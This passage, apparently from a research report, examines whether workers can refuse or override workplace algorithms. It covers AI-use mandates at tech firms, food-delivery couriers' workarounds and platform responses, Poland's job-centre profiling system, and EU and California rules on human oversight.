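Better software might not answer the workers' main objection. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 workers at call-centre companies in Britain and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. The workers had concerns about the technology but tended to trace them to managers, company culture and business models. A manager could still use a more accurate score to set an unreasonable target.

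Call-centre workers with higher status are monitored too. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) reports complaints from nurses who work in call centres for Kaiser Permanente, a US health care group. They said that Kaiser's surveillance tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of quality and safety. These nurses have professional training and more prestige than most call-centre agents, but they also work by phone, so their employer can easily record and time their work.

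Some workers have won limits on these tools through their unions. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which two-fifths of US union members said their contracts had provisions on such tools.

### Employers that told engineers to use AI

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo to staff in which he called "reflexive" use of AI a baseline expectation. Shopify would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews, and teams that wanted to hire would first have to show why AI couldn't do the work.

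Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, went further. That August, he said on the podcast *Cheeky Pint* that he had given engineers until the end of the week to set up the company's AI coding tools, and had fired some who had no good reason for not doing so. Engineers did not yet have to use the tools every day.

By 2026 some employees were competing to use as much AI as possible, which Mousicos (2026), in *What is Tokenmaxxing*, describes as a way to impress managers and co-workers. "Tokenmaxxing" is named after tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and that AI companies commonly charge for. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) reported in July that workplaces' costs were rising without a similar jump in productivity. Amazon scrapped a leaderboard of staff AI use, and Meta, Uber and AT&T capped how much AI staff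 could use, according to Constantin (2026), in *Tokenminimizing*.

In the autumn, Amazon told its engineers that not every task needs AI. Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026) reports that the company urged them to judge AI by its effect on customers and the business. The guidance came in a memo from Terk Terkowitz, a vice-president and senior engineer. *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)* (Neely, 2026) quotes him as telling engineers that if AI doesn't benefit their work, that is "a finding, not a failing". He asked them to document the reasons and share them with colleagues and their manager.

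The same memo recommends watching the bottom tenth of AI adopters to find teams that aren't embracing the tools, and warns that individuals who don't adopt them are falling behind. Neely points out that an engineer who reports that AI didn't help could end up in the group being watched.

The pressure persisted in late 2026. In a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries by the technology company Adaptavist, 52% said that, to meet their organisation's expectations, they used AI more than necessary. *Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports that 47% felt judged on how much they used AI instead of on the quality of their work, and 37% worried about losing their job if they didn't use it. In December, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026) described how Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, grades employees on AI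 but gives no credit for merely saving time.

### Using a tool and accepting its output

None of these rules required engineers to accept what the AI produced. An engineer can ask a coding tool for a change, read it, run the tests and discard the change, and the request still counts as use. Call-scoring software gives agents less freedom, although they never have to open it.

| Tool | Can the worker avoid it? | Can the worker reject its output? |
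|---|---|---|
| Suggested replies in customer chats | Yes, by ignoring them | Yes |
| Automatic call scoring | No | Only if a manager agrees to change the score |
| Coding tool with a usage target | Only by risking a poor review or dismissal | Usually |

Engineers' power to reject code also benefits their employer, because faulty code can break a product. It gives developers of coding tools much of the information they would get from voluntary users. The developers can study which changes engineers discard or rewrite, and automated tests provide further evidence of what went wrong. Compulsory use may therefore do little to stop developers learning about individual errors, as long as engineers can freely reject the output.

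That could change without anyone announcing a new rule. If a manager rewards a team for the share of its code that AI writes, every rejected change counts against the team. A deadline set on the assumption that engineers will accept most of the AI's work has a similar effect, because reading code carefully and rewriting it takes time. Engineers would then be worse off for disagreeing with the tool, like the judges in McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

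### What a target does to usage figures

A usage target makes it harder for the tool's developer to learn whether people would choose to use it. It can also distort the record of what they reject. Suppose an engineer makes 100 real requests a month and accepts 40 of the results, then adds 50 pointless requests to reach a target of 150. The tool is as useful as before, but its acceptance rate falls from 40% to 27% if the engineer discards all 50 extra results, or rises to 60% if the engineer accepts them and deletes them later.

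The best evidence of padding comes from the medical-device company that required 200 queries a month, although most of its staff were not software engineers. Gong and colleagues found that employees made about 3% of the month's queries on each working day in the first half, but 7% to 8% on each of the last few days. When branches halved the target, even people who had tried the assistant before the mandate sent fewer repeated or off-task queries. A developer could not have avoided the padding by studying only these early users, because the quota had distorted their use too.

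The mandate got people to try the assistant, and after three months 59.1% of employees had used it. Someone who has never opened a tool can't explain what is wrong with it, so a short period of compulsory use followed by a free choice might teach the tool's developers more than making it optional from the start. Coinbase's demand that engineers at least set up the tools could have worked this way, but the company fired people who hadn't done so, which made it harder for the rest to admit that a tool didn't help.

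Padding can also be profitable for the developer. Compelled use protected the developer's contract in the earlier renewal example, and a developer that charges by the token can earn more from pointless requests until the buyer objects to the bill. Employers did notice the bills in 2026, but the responses Constantin describes, caps and the end of a leaderboard, were changes in how they manage staff. A developer can't learn from a large bill which features engineers dislike.

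Engineers may be blamed less than teachers for refusing to use an AI tool. *You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (Kapani, 2026) puts adoption of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code at 78% but daily use at only 50%. One leader called low use of AI tools a procurement problem, meaning that the fault lies with what the company bought. Kawakami and colleagues expect school districts to blame the teachers when use is low. Amazon also respects engineers' judgement by inviting them to report where AI doesn't help, but its warning about people falling behind puts the blame back on them.

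Caps on use also make the figures harder to interpret. An engineer who stops using a tool because the monthly allowance is running out looks the same in the logs as one who has given up on it.

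## Food-delivery couriers and platform algorithms

Food-delivery couriers are less free to ignore software than engineers, who can delete a coding tool's suggestion and still do the job. Couriers get instructions from an app that also sets their pay and deadlines. The platform, the company that runs the app, both develops the software and uses it to direct couriers. It often loses money when they find ways around the app, so it has a strong reason to study what they do, despite their low status.

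### How the app runs a delivery

When a customer places an order, the software offers it to a nearby courier, taking into account the distance and how long the food will take to prepare. The courier has a short time to accept or reject it. *Odds stacked against workers* (Van Doorn and Chen, 2021), which draws on interviews with 33 couriers in New York and 46 in Beijing, describes how couriers must notify the platform when they accept an order, reach the restaurant, collect the food, reach the customer and hand it over. Most platforms pay per delivery, so time spent waiting for a slow kitchen usually earns nothing.

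*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research, identifies six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers direct workers by restricting or recommending options, evaluate them by recording and rating what they do, and discipline them by rewarding or replacing them. A delivery platform can do all six through one app. For example, it can confine couriers to a zone, track their location, pay bonuses for busy periods and block their accounts.

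Deadlines cause much of the conflict. Meituan, a large Chinese platform, said in 2021 that it calculated each journey time in four ways, used the longest result and added a buffer. But a rider told AFP that the deadline included the restaurant's cooking time and that the system made it hard to reject orders from slow restaurants (Seow and Zhang, 2021). Meituan said riders could contest unfair fines, though another rider said it was useless to complain.

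Riders can also make a bad deadline look reasonable by breaking traffic laws to meet it. Suppose a journey takes 30 minutes for riders who stop at red lights and 26 for those who don't. If the platform sets future deadlines from past journeys, the riders who run the lights will shorten the deadline for everyone. The records will show punctual deliveries and no sign of a problem.

A courier who refuses an order loses the fee and sometimes later work. Earlier studies found that platforms gave fewer or later offers to couriers who often rejected orders or delivered late, and that Deliveroo and Foodora limited low-ranked couriers' access to the best shifts. Couriers often can't tell how much one refusal will count against them, because platforms change their standards and don't fully explain them.

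### Algoactivism

Kellogg and colleagues call workers' resistance to this kind of control "algoactivism", and much of it is individual. Some Uber drivers logged off to avoid long trips. Some Airbnb hosts who wanted long-term guests set filters to screen out short-term ones, because the site could penalise hosts for declining requests.

Workers also organise, for example through forums where they warn each other about bad clients. Others argue publicly that an algorithm is unfair, or use the law and union contracts to limit it. The union at the delivery company UPS won an agreement that the company could not discipline drivers based on tracking data alone.

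Some food couriers fake their phone's location or work through more than one account. Others repeatedly reject an order, hoping the app will raise the fee, or log off together to create a shortage. Most research on these tactics relies on what workers say about them, so it doesn't establish how the platforms respond.

### How managers find a workaround

Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, examined whether workers inadvertently strengthen the systems they are resisting. They carried out 37 interviews with 17 people, including engineers, data scientists and operations managers, who had worked for a total of ten food and grocery platforms.

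Managers said they often discovered a workaround by luck, sometimes a week or two after it began. They might notice that a courier had completed an implausible number of orders or received a payment nobody could explain. They noticed some workarounds only after couriers across a whole market had adopted them.

To work out what was happening, the managers first checked for a fault in their own system. If they suspected that a courier had faked a location, they could check whether the phone was using Wi-Fi or a mobile network, or ask the restaurant whether the courier had collected the food.

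Some schemes involved other people. At one platform, couriers posed as customers, ordered food from a restaurant that had agreed to take part, collected it and then cancelled the order. The platform had to pay the restaurant for the prepared food, and the restaurant gave the courier a share.

Platforms responded to the commonest workarounds with changes to the software:

| What couriers did | What the platform introduced |
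|---|---|
| Rejected orders to push up the fee | A maximum fee, £45 at one platform |
| Marked orders as delivered without delivering them | A two-digit code to confirm the handover |
| Shared, rented or duplicated accounts | Regular face checks |
| Faked their location | New versions of the app, and plans for couriers to scan a code at the restaurant |

The handover code seems to have worked. A manager said that using it more often cut the share of orders falsely marked as delivered from about 2% to about 0.2%. The code also adds time to honest couriers' deliveries.

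Platforms combined these checks with penalties. One manager said couriers first received a notice and a warning, then a temporary block, and finally a permanent one. Another platform blocked couriers for a couple of hours after a suspicious transaction, and the block could also cost them a bonus.

Many of the couriers' workarounds left money missing from the platforms' accounts, although workarounds can also make a tool look successful. A platform that looks for missing money will learn more about fraud than about dangerous deadlines, because a rider who runs a red light to meet a deadline doesn't affect the accounts in this way.

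The company did not always respond even to fraud. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 it knew about a lot of fraud but "nobody cared" because the business was growing. Another said that anti-fraud staff still clashed with the heads of national operations, whose targets rewarded growth.

### Learning that tightens control

Dasgupta and colleagues argue that couriers end up as unpaid testers and debuggers of the systems that control them. The platform learns from each trick where its rules are weak, and the fix usually applies to every courier, including those who never used the trick.

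Raising the fee when couriers reject an order is a way to learn from refusals. If five couriers turn down £4 for a long trip up a hill, the app might offer £5, which is closer to what the trip is worth to them. But couriers discovered that they could also raise the fee for an ordinary trip by rejecting it together. The maximum fee of £45 limits that tactic, but also limits what the app can offer for an unusually bad job. Since £45 is a lot for one delivery, the cap may rarely affect couriers who aren't using the tactic. The study doesn't report how often couriers reach it.

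The delivery platforms learned a great deal from low-status workers but used what they learned mainly to protect their own income. The failure-loop argument does not account for this, because it implies that developers learn little from workers who lack the power to refuse. Managers who see a workaround as a failure of control may never ask why workers found it attractive.

Closing a loophole can still help some couriers. Managers said that those who faked their location took work from others. Some of the behaviour that Dasgupta and colleagues treat as resistance may also be theft. A courier who keeps a customer's dinner may have no objection to the app, in which case the platform can stop the theft without missing a chance to improve the app. The researchers did not interview couriers, so they can't separate grievances from opportunism.

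The managers were also an unusual group. The researchers identified 89 people through LinkedIn and company websites, but only nine agreed to an interview. The other eight of the 17 managers came through personal contacts and other participants. Ten of the 17 worked for the same platform or had recently left it. The researchers had no internal documents to check the managers' accounts against. The study is good evidence that platforms sometimes tighten control in response to workarounds, but it can't show how often they do or whether couriers are worse off overall.

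Strikes seem to get a different response. One manager said that "no automated system can fix" a strike, and that the company was open to talks with unions that wanted to work constructively. Another described a team that met protesting couriers to look for common ground on pay.

But the platforms had also learned to withstand strikes. When couriers are scarce, the software can remove busy restaurants from the app so that customers don't place orders nobody will deliver. One company stopped updating its software during strikes, in case a breakdown led newspapers to report that riders had brought down the platform. A manager there said that a strike just before Valentine's Day had cost "like 13k", which was "peanuts" to the business.

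Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that strikes may be more likely than individual tricks to lead to talks and concessions. That is plausible, since managers can't treat a public strike as a software fault, but the study gives no example of a lasting improvement that followed a strike.

### When couriers are scarce

Couriers probably have more influence when a platform is short of them or when they can easily switch to a rival. Platforms already raise fees in areas where they expect a shortage. One manager said that if couriers withdrew without notice, the company might assume that a competitor was paying more. It would then mistake a protest for what Hirschman calls exit, and might raise pay without learning that the couriers were angry about something else, such as deadlines.

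Van Doorn and Chen's fieldwork suggests that even the gains in pay may not last. Couriers in both New York and Beijing said that work was plentiful and paid well at first, but that pay and conditions then got worse. The platforms still wanted to keep couriers and recruit more, and they tried to do this partly through game-like bonus schemes that obscured the cuts. A platform that needs couriers can therefore spend money on keeping them logged in without making the work better.

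Some evidence suggests that competition between platforms helped couriers in China. Dao Insights' *Why did Meituan go viral for ditching late delivery fines for riders* says that JD.com, which had just started a delivery service, and other competitors pushed platforms to treat riders better to attract them. This is one trade publication's interpretation, and other pressures were also building.

### What changed in China

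In November 2026, China's official trade union federation announced that 18 large delivery, ride-hailing and freight platforms had signed agreements, covering more than 25 million workers, on their algorithms and working rules. According to *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (赵, 2026), Meituan and its rival Taobao Flash Sale have stopped deducting money for late deliveries.

Meituan replaced the fines with a points system modelled on the one for driving licences. Riders lose points for being late, and those who lose too many may have to take training or stop accepting orders for a time, so lateness can still reduce their income.

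中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026) reports that in some trial cities late deliveries rose by only about 0.8% after fines for lateness ended, while complaints fell by 12%. This suggests the fines did little to make deliveries punctual, although the article doesn't compare the trial cities with others. One rider told reporters that the change had little direct effect on him because he was usually on time, and that he would have liked another five or ten minutes per delivery.

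Other changes did affect the deadlines. Since late July 2026, an app used in parts of Suzhou has extended riders' deadlines by the time they spend at red lights, and three platforms have promised trials in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). Meituan told Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, that it used to estimate this waiting time but now calculates it from live traffic-light data and the rider's location and route. Riders here get more time because of location data similar to what platforms elsewhere use to catch cheating.

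Meituan has also responded to the old complaint about slow kitchens. *美团推进算法治理优化* (云飞, 2026) reports that Meituan gave some restaurants a free device intended to reduce waits and changed how it assigned orders. Riders' average wait per order at those restaurants fell by 18% in a year. In seven cities, riders can now rate customers and block orders from bad ones. These are the company's own figures, but the changes would make the app more useful to riders and less punitive. A rider told China Daily that he used to get up to 12 orders at a time and now gets no more than six or seven, with more reasonable deadlines.

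It is hard to attribute the change to any one cause. Meituan first tried ending fines for some riders in 2022, before JD.com entered the market and before the union federation and its partners issued guidelines for negotiating over algorithms in March 2026. Neither event can have started the change, though both may have sped it up. The government was also pressing the platforms. *中央社会工作部：开展平台算法综合治理* (沈, 2026) describes an official campaign on their algorithms that covered eight large companies in 2025 and expanded to 25 large and local ones in 2026.

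Riders' complaints influenced the agreements. The union federation held 68 meetings to gather opinions, and made fines for late deliveries, unclear commissions and poor appeal procedures central to the negotiations. Riders had complained about these problems for years, but now an official body was raising them with the platforms and planned to monitor their response.

Hong Kong, where the mainland campaign does not apply, offers a rough comparison. Global Voices' *Hong Kong workers strike against the algorithmic exploitation of Keeta* (2025) describes a strike at Keeta, Meituan's service there. One critic said that Keeta's "Grab the Task" alerts forced riders to check the app while driving. That same summer, Meituan was expanding its no-fines trial on the mainland, and the trial reached 22 cities by August, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late*. The markets differ in other ways, but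 Meituan's experience with mainland riders did not prevent a safety dispute in Hong Kong.

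## Legal rights to override, and Poland's job centres

If workers can't safely disagree with a tool, a government could give them a legal right to do so. Poland did this in 2014, when its job centres began using an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. Staff could change any result, but they hardly ever did.

### A right that staff rarely used

The algorithm scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records, and a client counsellor filled in the rest during an interview. The software then recommended one of three profiles. Profile I was for people the formula rated most employable, who could get less help than people in profile II, the group eligible to apply for the widest range. People in profile III, about a third of the unemployed, could not join most training and job programmes. There was no procedure for appealing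 against a profile.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite a 2015 letter from the labour ministry reporting that counsellors changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts the early rate at just under 1%, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska later put it below 4%. Many counsellors knew how to change a profile, since 49.3% had done it at least once.

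The ministry had made changing a profile unattractive. Counsellors had to type a justification for each change, which the ministry could see. A warning highlighted in green reminded them that the system registered all changes. According to AlgorithmWatch, staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

The paperwork alone can't explain such a low rate. Allegheny County's hotline supervisors also had to write down their reasons, yet they rejected many of the investigations their tool marked as mandatory. Polish counsellors had far less time. In 2014 each looked after an average of 234 unemployed people. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each required question.

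Some counsellors also had a reason not to correct a profile that unfairly hurt an unemployed person, because correcting it meant more work for them. One said that people in profile III needed only short, occasional appointments, which gave her more time for those she could help.

In its handbook, the ministry told counsellors they could change a result if a person's attitude didn't match their answers. It worried that people would lie to get help they weren't entitled to. The ministry therefore encouraged counsellors to look for dishonest clients much more than for mistakes in the formula.

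Counsellors could also influence the result without overriding it. The form listed 22 reasons for having trouble finding work, and homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor chose "too much competition" for some homeless people and a lack of job-search skills for others. Clients learned to influence the result too. *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020) reports that the questions began to circulate online, and that some people gave answers that would put them in profile III so the job centre would lose interest in them.

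*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes counsellors' workarounds as "invisible". If a counsellor picked "too much competition" and accepted the resulting profile, the ministry's records would show agreement with the algorithm, but not that the form needed another answer.

In 2014 the ministry produced a report on counsellors' reasons for changing profiles, based on the overrides it could see. Internal documents show that it had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, partly for budget reasons. In 2015 it changed the targets to 70% and 15%. These targets were one of the system's basic faults, but the counsellors' reasons could reveal little about them because counsellors could change a person's profile but not challenge the targets.

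### How profiling ended

In 2016 the ministry surveyed job centres, and 327 replied. Flaszyńska reports that 44.6% of them said profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1% wanted the rules changed. Job centres objected particularly to the fixed list of help allowed for each profile. The system stayed in use for three more years.

The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and the Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in court. In June 2018 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which personal data the system could use. Parliament abolished profiling in April 2019, and job centres stopped assigning profiles on 15 June. Flaszyńska attributes the decision mainly to the ruling and to the ministry's evaluation, so staff opinions probably had some influence.

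The ministry then kept the questionnaire as an optional aid and revised it after 129 job centres proposed changes. Counsellors could now type answers in their own words and no longer had to calculate a score. As the tool's developer, the ministry did learn from low-status workers, but it made these changes only after the law had ended compulsory profiling. It left the scoring formula unchanged, saying that the measurements had to stay reliable.

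In January 2020 Flaszyńska asked every job centre whether it could still identify people who were far from finding work. All 317 that replied said they could. One had kept the old categories under its own letter codes, which suggests its staff found the categories useful once they no longer restricted the help available.

Flaszyńska calls those restrictions a serious mistake, but also points out that counsellors could always have changed a profile. The written rules did allow this, but her point makes counsellors partly responsible for not using an option that the ministry had warned them it was monitoring.

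### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and public services. Under *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, the people who oversee such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's recommendations. Article 14 mainly covers how developers design the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

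These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

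Article 14 alone would have changed little for Polish counsellors, whose software already let them reject a result. They needed more time and an assurance that changing a result would not be held against them. The duty to give overseers enough authority might have helped, but the Act does not expressly protect them from discipline. The Act might not have covered the Polish system, because its preamble excludes software that only applies rules written by people.

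The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 does include that protection. It applies to companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food-delivery platforms. They must give the people they assign to oversee automated decisions the authority to override those decisions, and may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so it is too early to know how well the protection works.

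It covers the platform's reviewers, though, not its couriers. A courier can demand an explanation of some decisions and ask for a review, and only a person may decide to suspend or close a courier's account. But a courier who thinks a deadline is dangerous can't overrule it.

### Physicians and ordinary workers in California

US courts protect judges' discretion to override risk scores, and some nurses have won safeguards through union contracts. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software, including AI, deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision.

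A bill to protect ordinary workers was less successful. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom, who had signed SB 1120, vetoed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relied mainly on the system's output, a person would have had to review that output along with other evidence. Newsom objected that the restrictions were too broad. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, introduced a successor, SB 947, in 2026.

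The two bills dealt with different problems, so the contrast between them isn't good evidence that the law protects people who already have high status. SB 1120 governs who may refuse care to a patient, whereas SB 7 was about decisions employers make about their workers. SB 7 would not have given a nurse the right to dismiss an alert, or a hotline worker the right to reject a risk score.

SB 1120 may also do less for physicians than it seems to, because it reserves a decision for them without protecting them from an employer who dislikes what they decide. UnitedHealth already says that only its medical directors can end coverage, and a law like SB 1120 would leave in place the targets that naviHealth's care coordinators allegedly had to meet.

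Each of these laws lets whoever formally makes or oversees a decision override the tool. The EU's laws don't mention prestige or professional rank, but the employer usually chooses the overseer. For software that scores calls, the overseer would probably be a manager, so the agent whose calls are scored would gain nothing directly. The law therefore tends to reinforce status when employers give authority to more senior staff. In Poland, low-status counsellors had the authority but were not secure enough to use it.

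California's privacy regulator has also adopted rules on automated decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal, which employers must follow from January 2027. The rules apply when technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. An employer can avoid them by involving someone who understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This gives employers an incentive to appoint reviewers and to exaggerate how much reviewing they do.

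### Can people do what these laws expect?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws, and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but most research suggests that they can't reliably. As a result, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms, and let agencies and vendors pass the blame to frontline staff. Kawakami and colleagues make a similar point about unwarranted blame, but Green's criticism applies to high-status workers too.

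Some of the evidence on high-status workers supports Green. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Medical training doesn't prevent over-reliance. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

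Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until its justification passed a public review. Poland's ministry would have struggled to meet these requirements, since it refused to disclose its formula until a court ruled against it in 2016.

One reply is that many studies of oversight underestimate the effect of working conditions. *How Context Matters* finds that policy, organisation, professional factors, technology and the limits of human judgement all affected how staff oversaw the Polish system. If a counsellor has 20 seconds for a question and must justify any change to a profile, a low override rate is poor evidence that the counsellor can't recognise a bad result.

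Evidence from child welfare supports this reply, showing that people do not always defer to a computer, even in low-status jobs. Allegheny's hotline staff, who could open a family's records, overrode faulty scores more often than correct ones. The Colorado teams that Eiermann and colleagues observed seldom changed a decision to match a score.

Better conditions don't guarantee good judgement, as the bail judges show. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework in which catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions work. A right to override helps only with the last. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) questions several assumptions, including that operators have the authority to decide and a suitable way to override the system.

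*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding the system carry "no career cost" and that training include cases where the system is known to be wrong. Employers could also use these cases to test human oversight before relying on it. If trained counsellors with enough time still accepted most of the errors, Green would be right about that tool, and a stronger right to override would not help.

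Courts can also treat a decision as automated even if a person nominally reviews it. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under data protection law if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, a job centre that left more than 99% of profiles unchanged might struggle to argue that its counsellors made the decisions.

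### Getting overrides to the developer

The AI Act could give developers much of the information they need. High-risk systems will have to record events automatically. Organisations using them will have to keep the logs for at least six months, monitor the system and, where relevant, inform its provider, which is usually the developer. The provider will have to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after it goes on the market.

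None of these duties expressly requires a record of each override and the worker's reason for it. An employer might therefore log what the system recommended but not what the worker decided. A more useful rule would require employers to log the recommendation, the final decision and a short reason, and to send these records to the provider regularly. The rule could also require the provider to report what it changed in response.

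Such a log can also discourage the disagreements it is supposed to record, as Poland's did. One solution would be to send overrides to the provider under a code instead of the worker's name, and to bar employers from using override counts in performance reviews. The provider could still see whose disagreements tended to be right, but a manager would find it harder to spot someone who overrides carelessly.

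Even a complete record of overrides would miss the errors that workers accept. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 Polish profiles were wrong. At the early override rate, counsellors would have changed 580 profiles. Even if every change had corrected an error, 9,420 wrong profiles would have remained. The law could also require employers or providers to check a random sample of accepted results.

The Platform Work Directive relies less on people overriding automated decisions. Platforms must evaluate how these decisions affect workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, including changing the system or ending its use where appropriate. A delivery platform that developed its own software has this duty as the developer, whether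 or not couriers can refuse the software's decisions.
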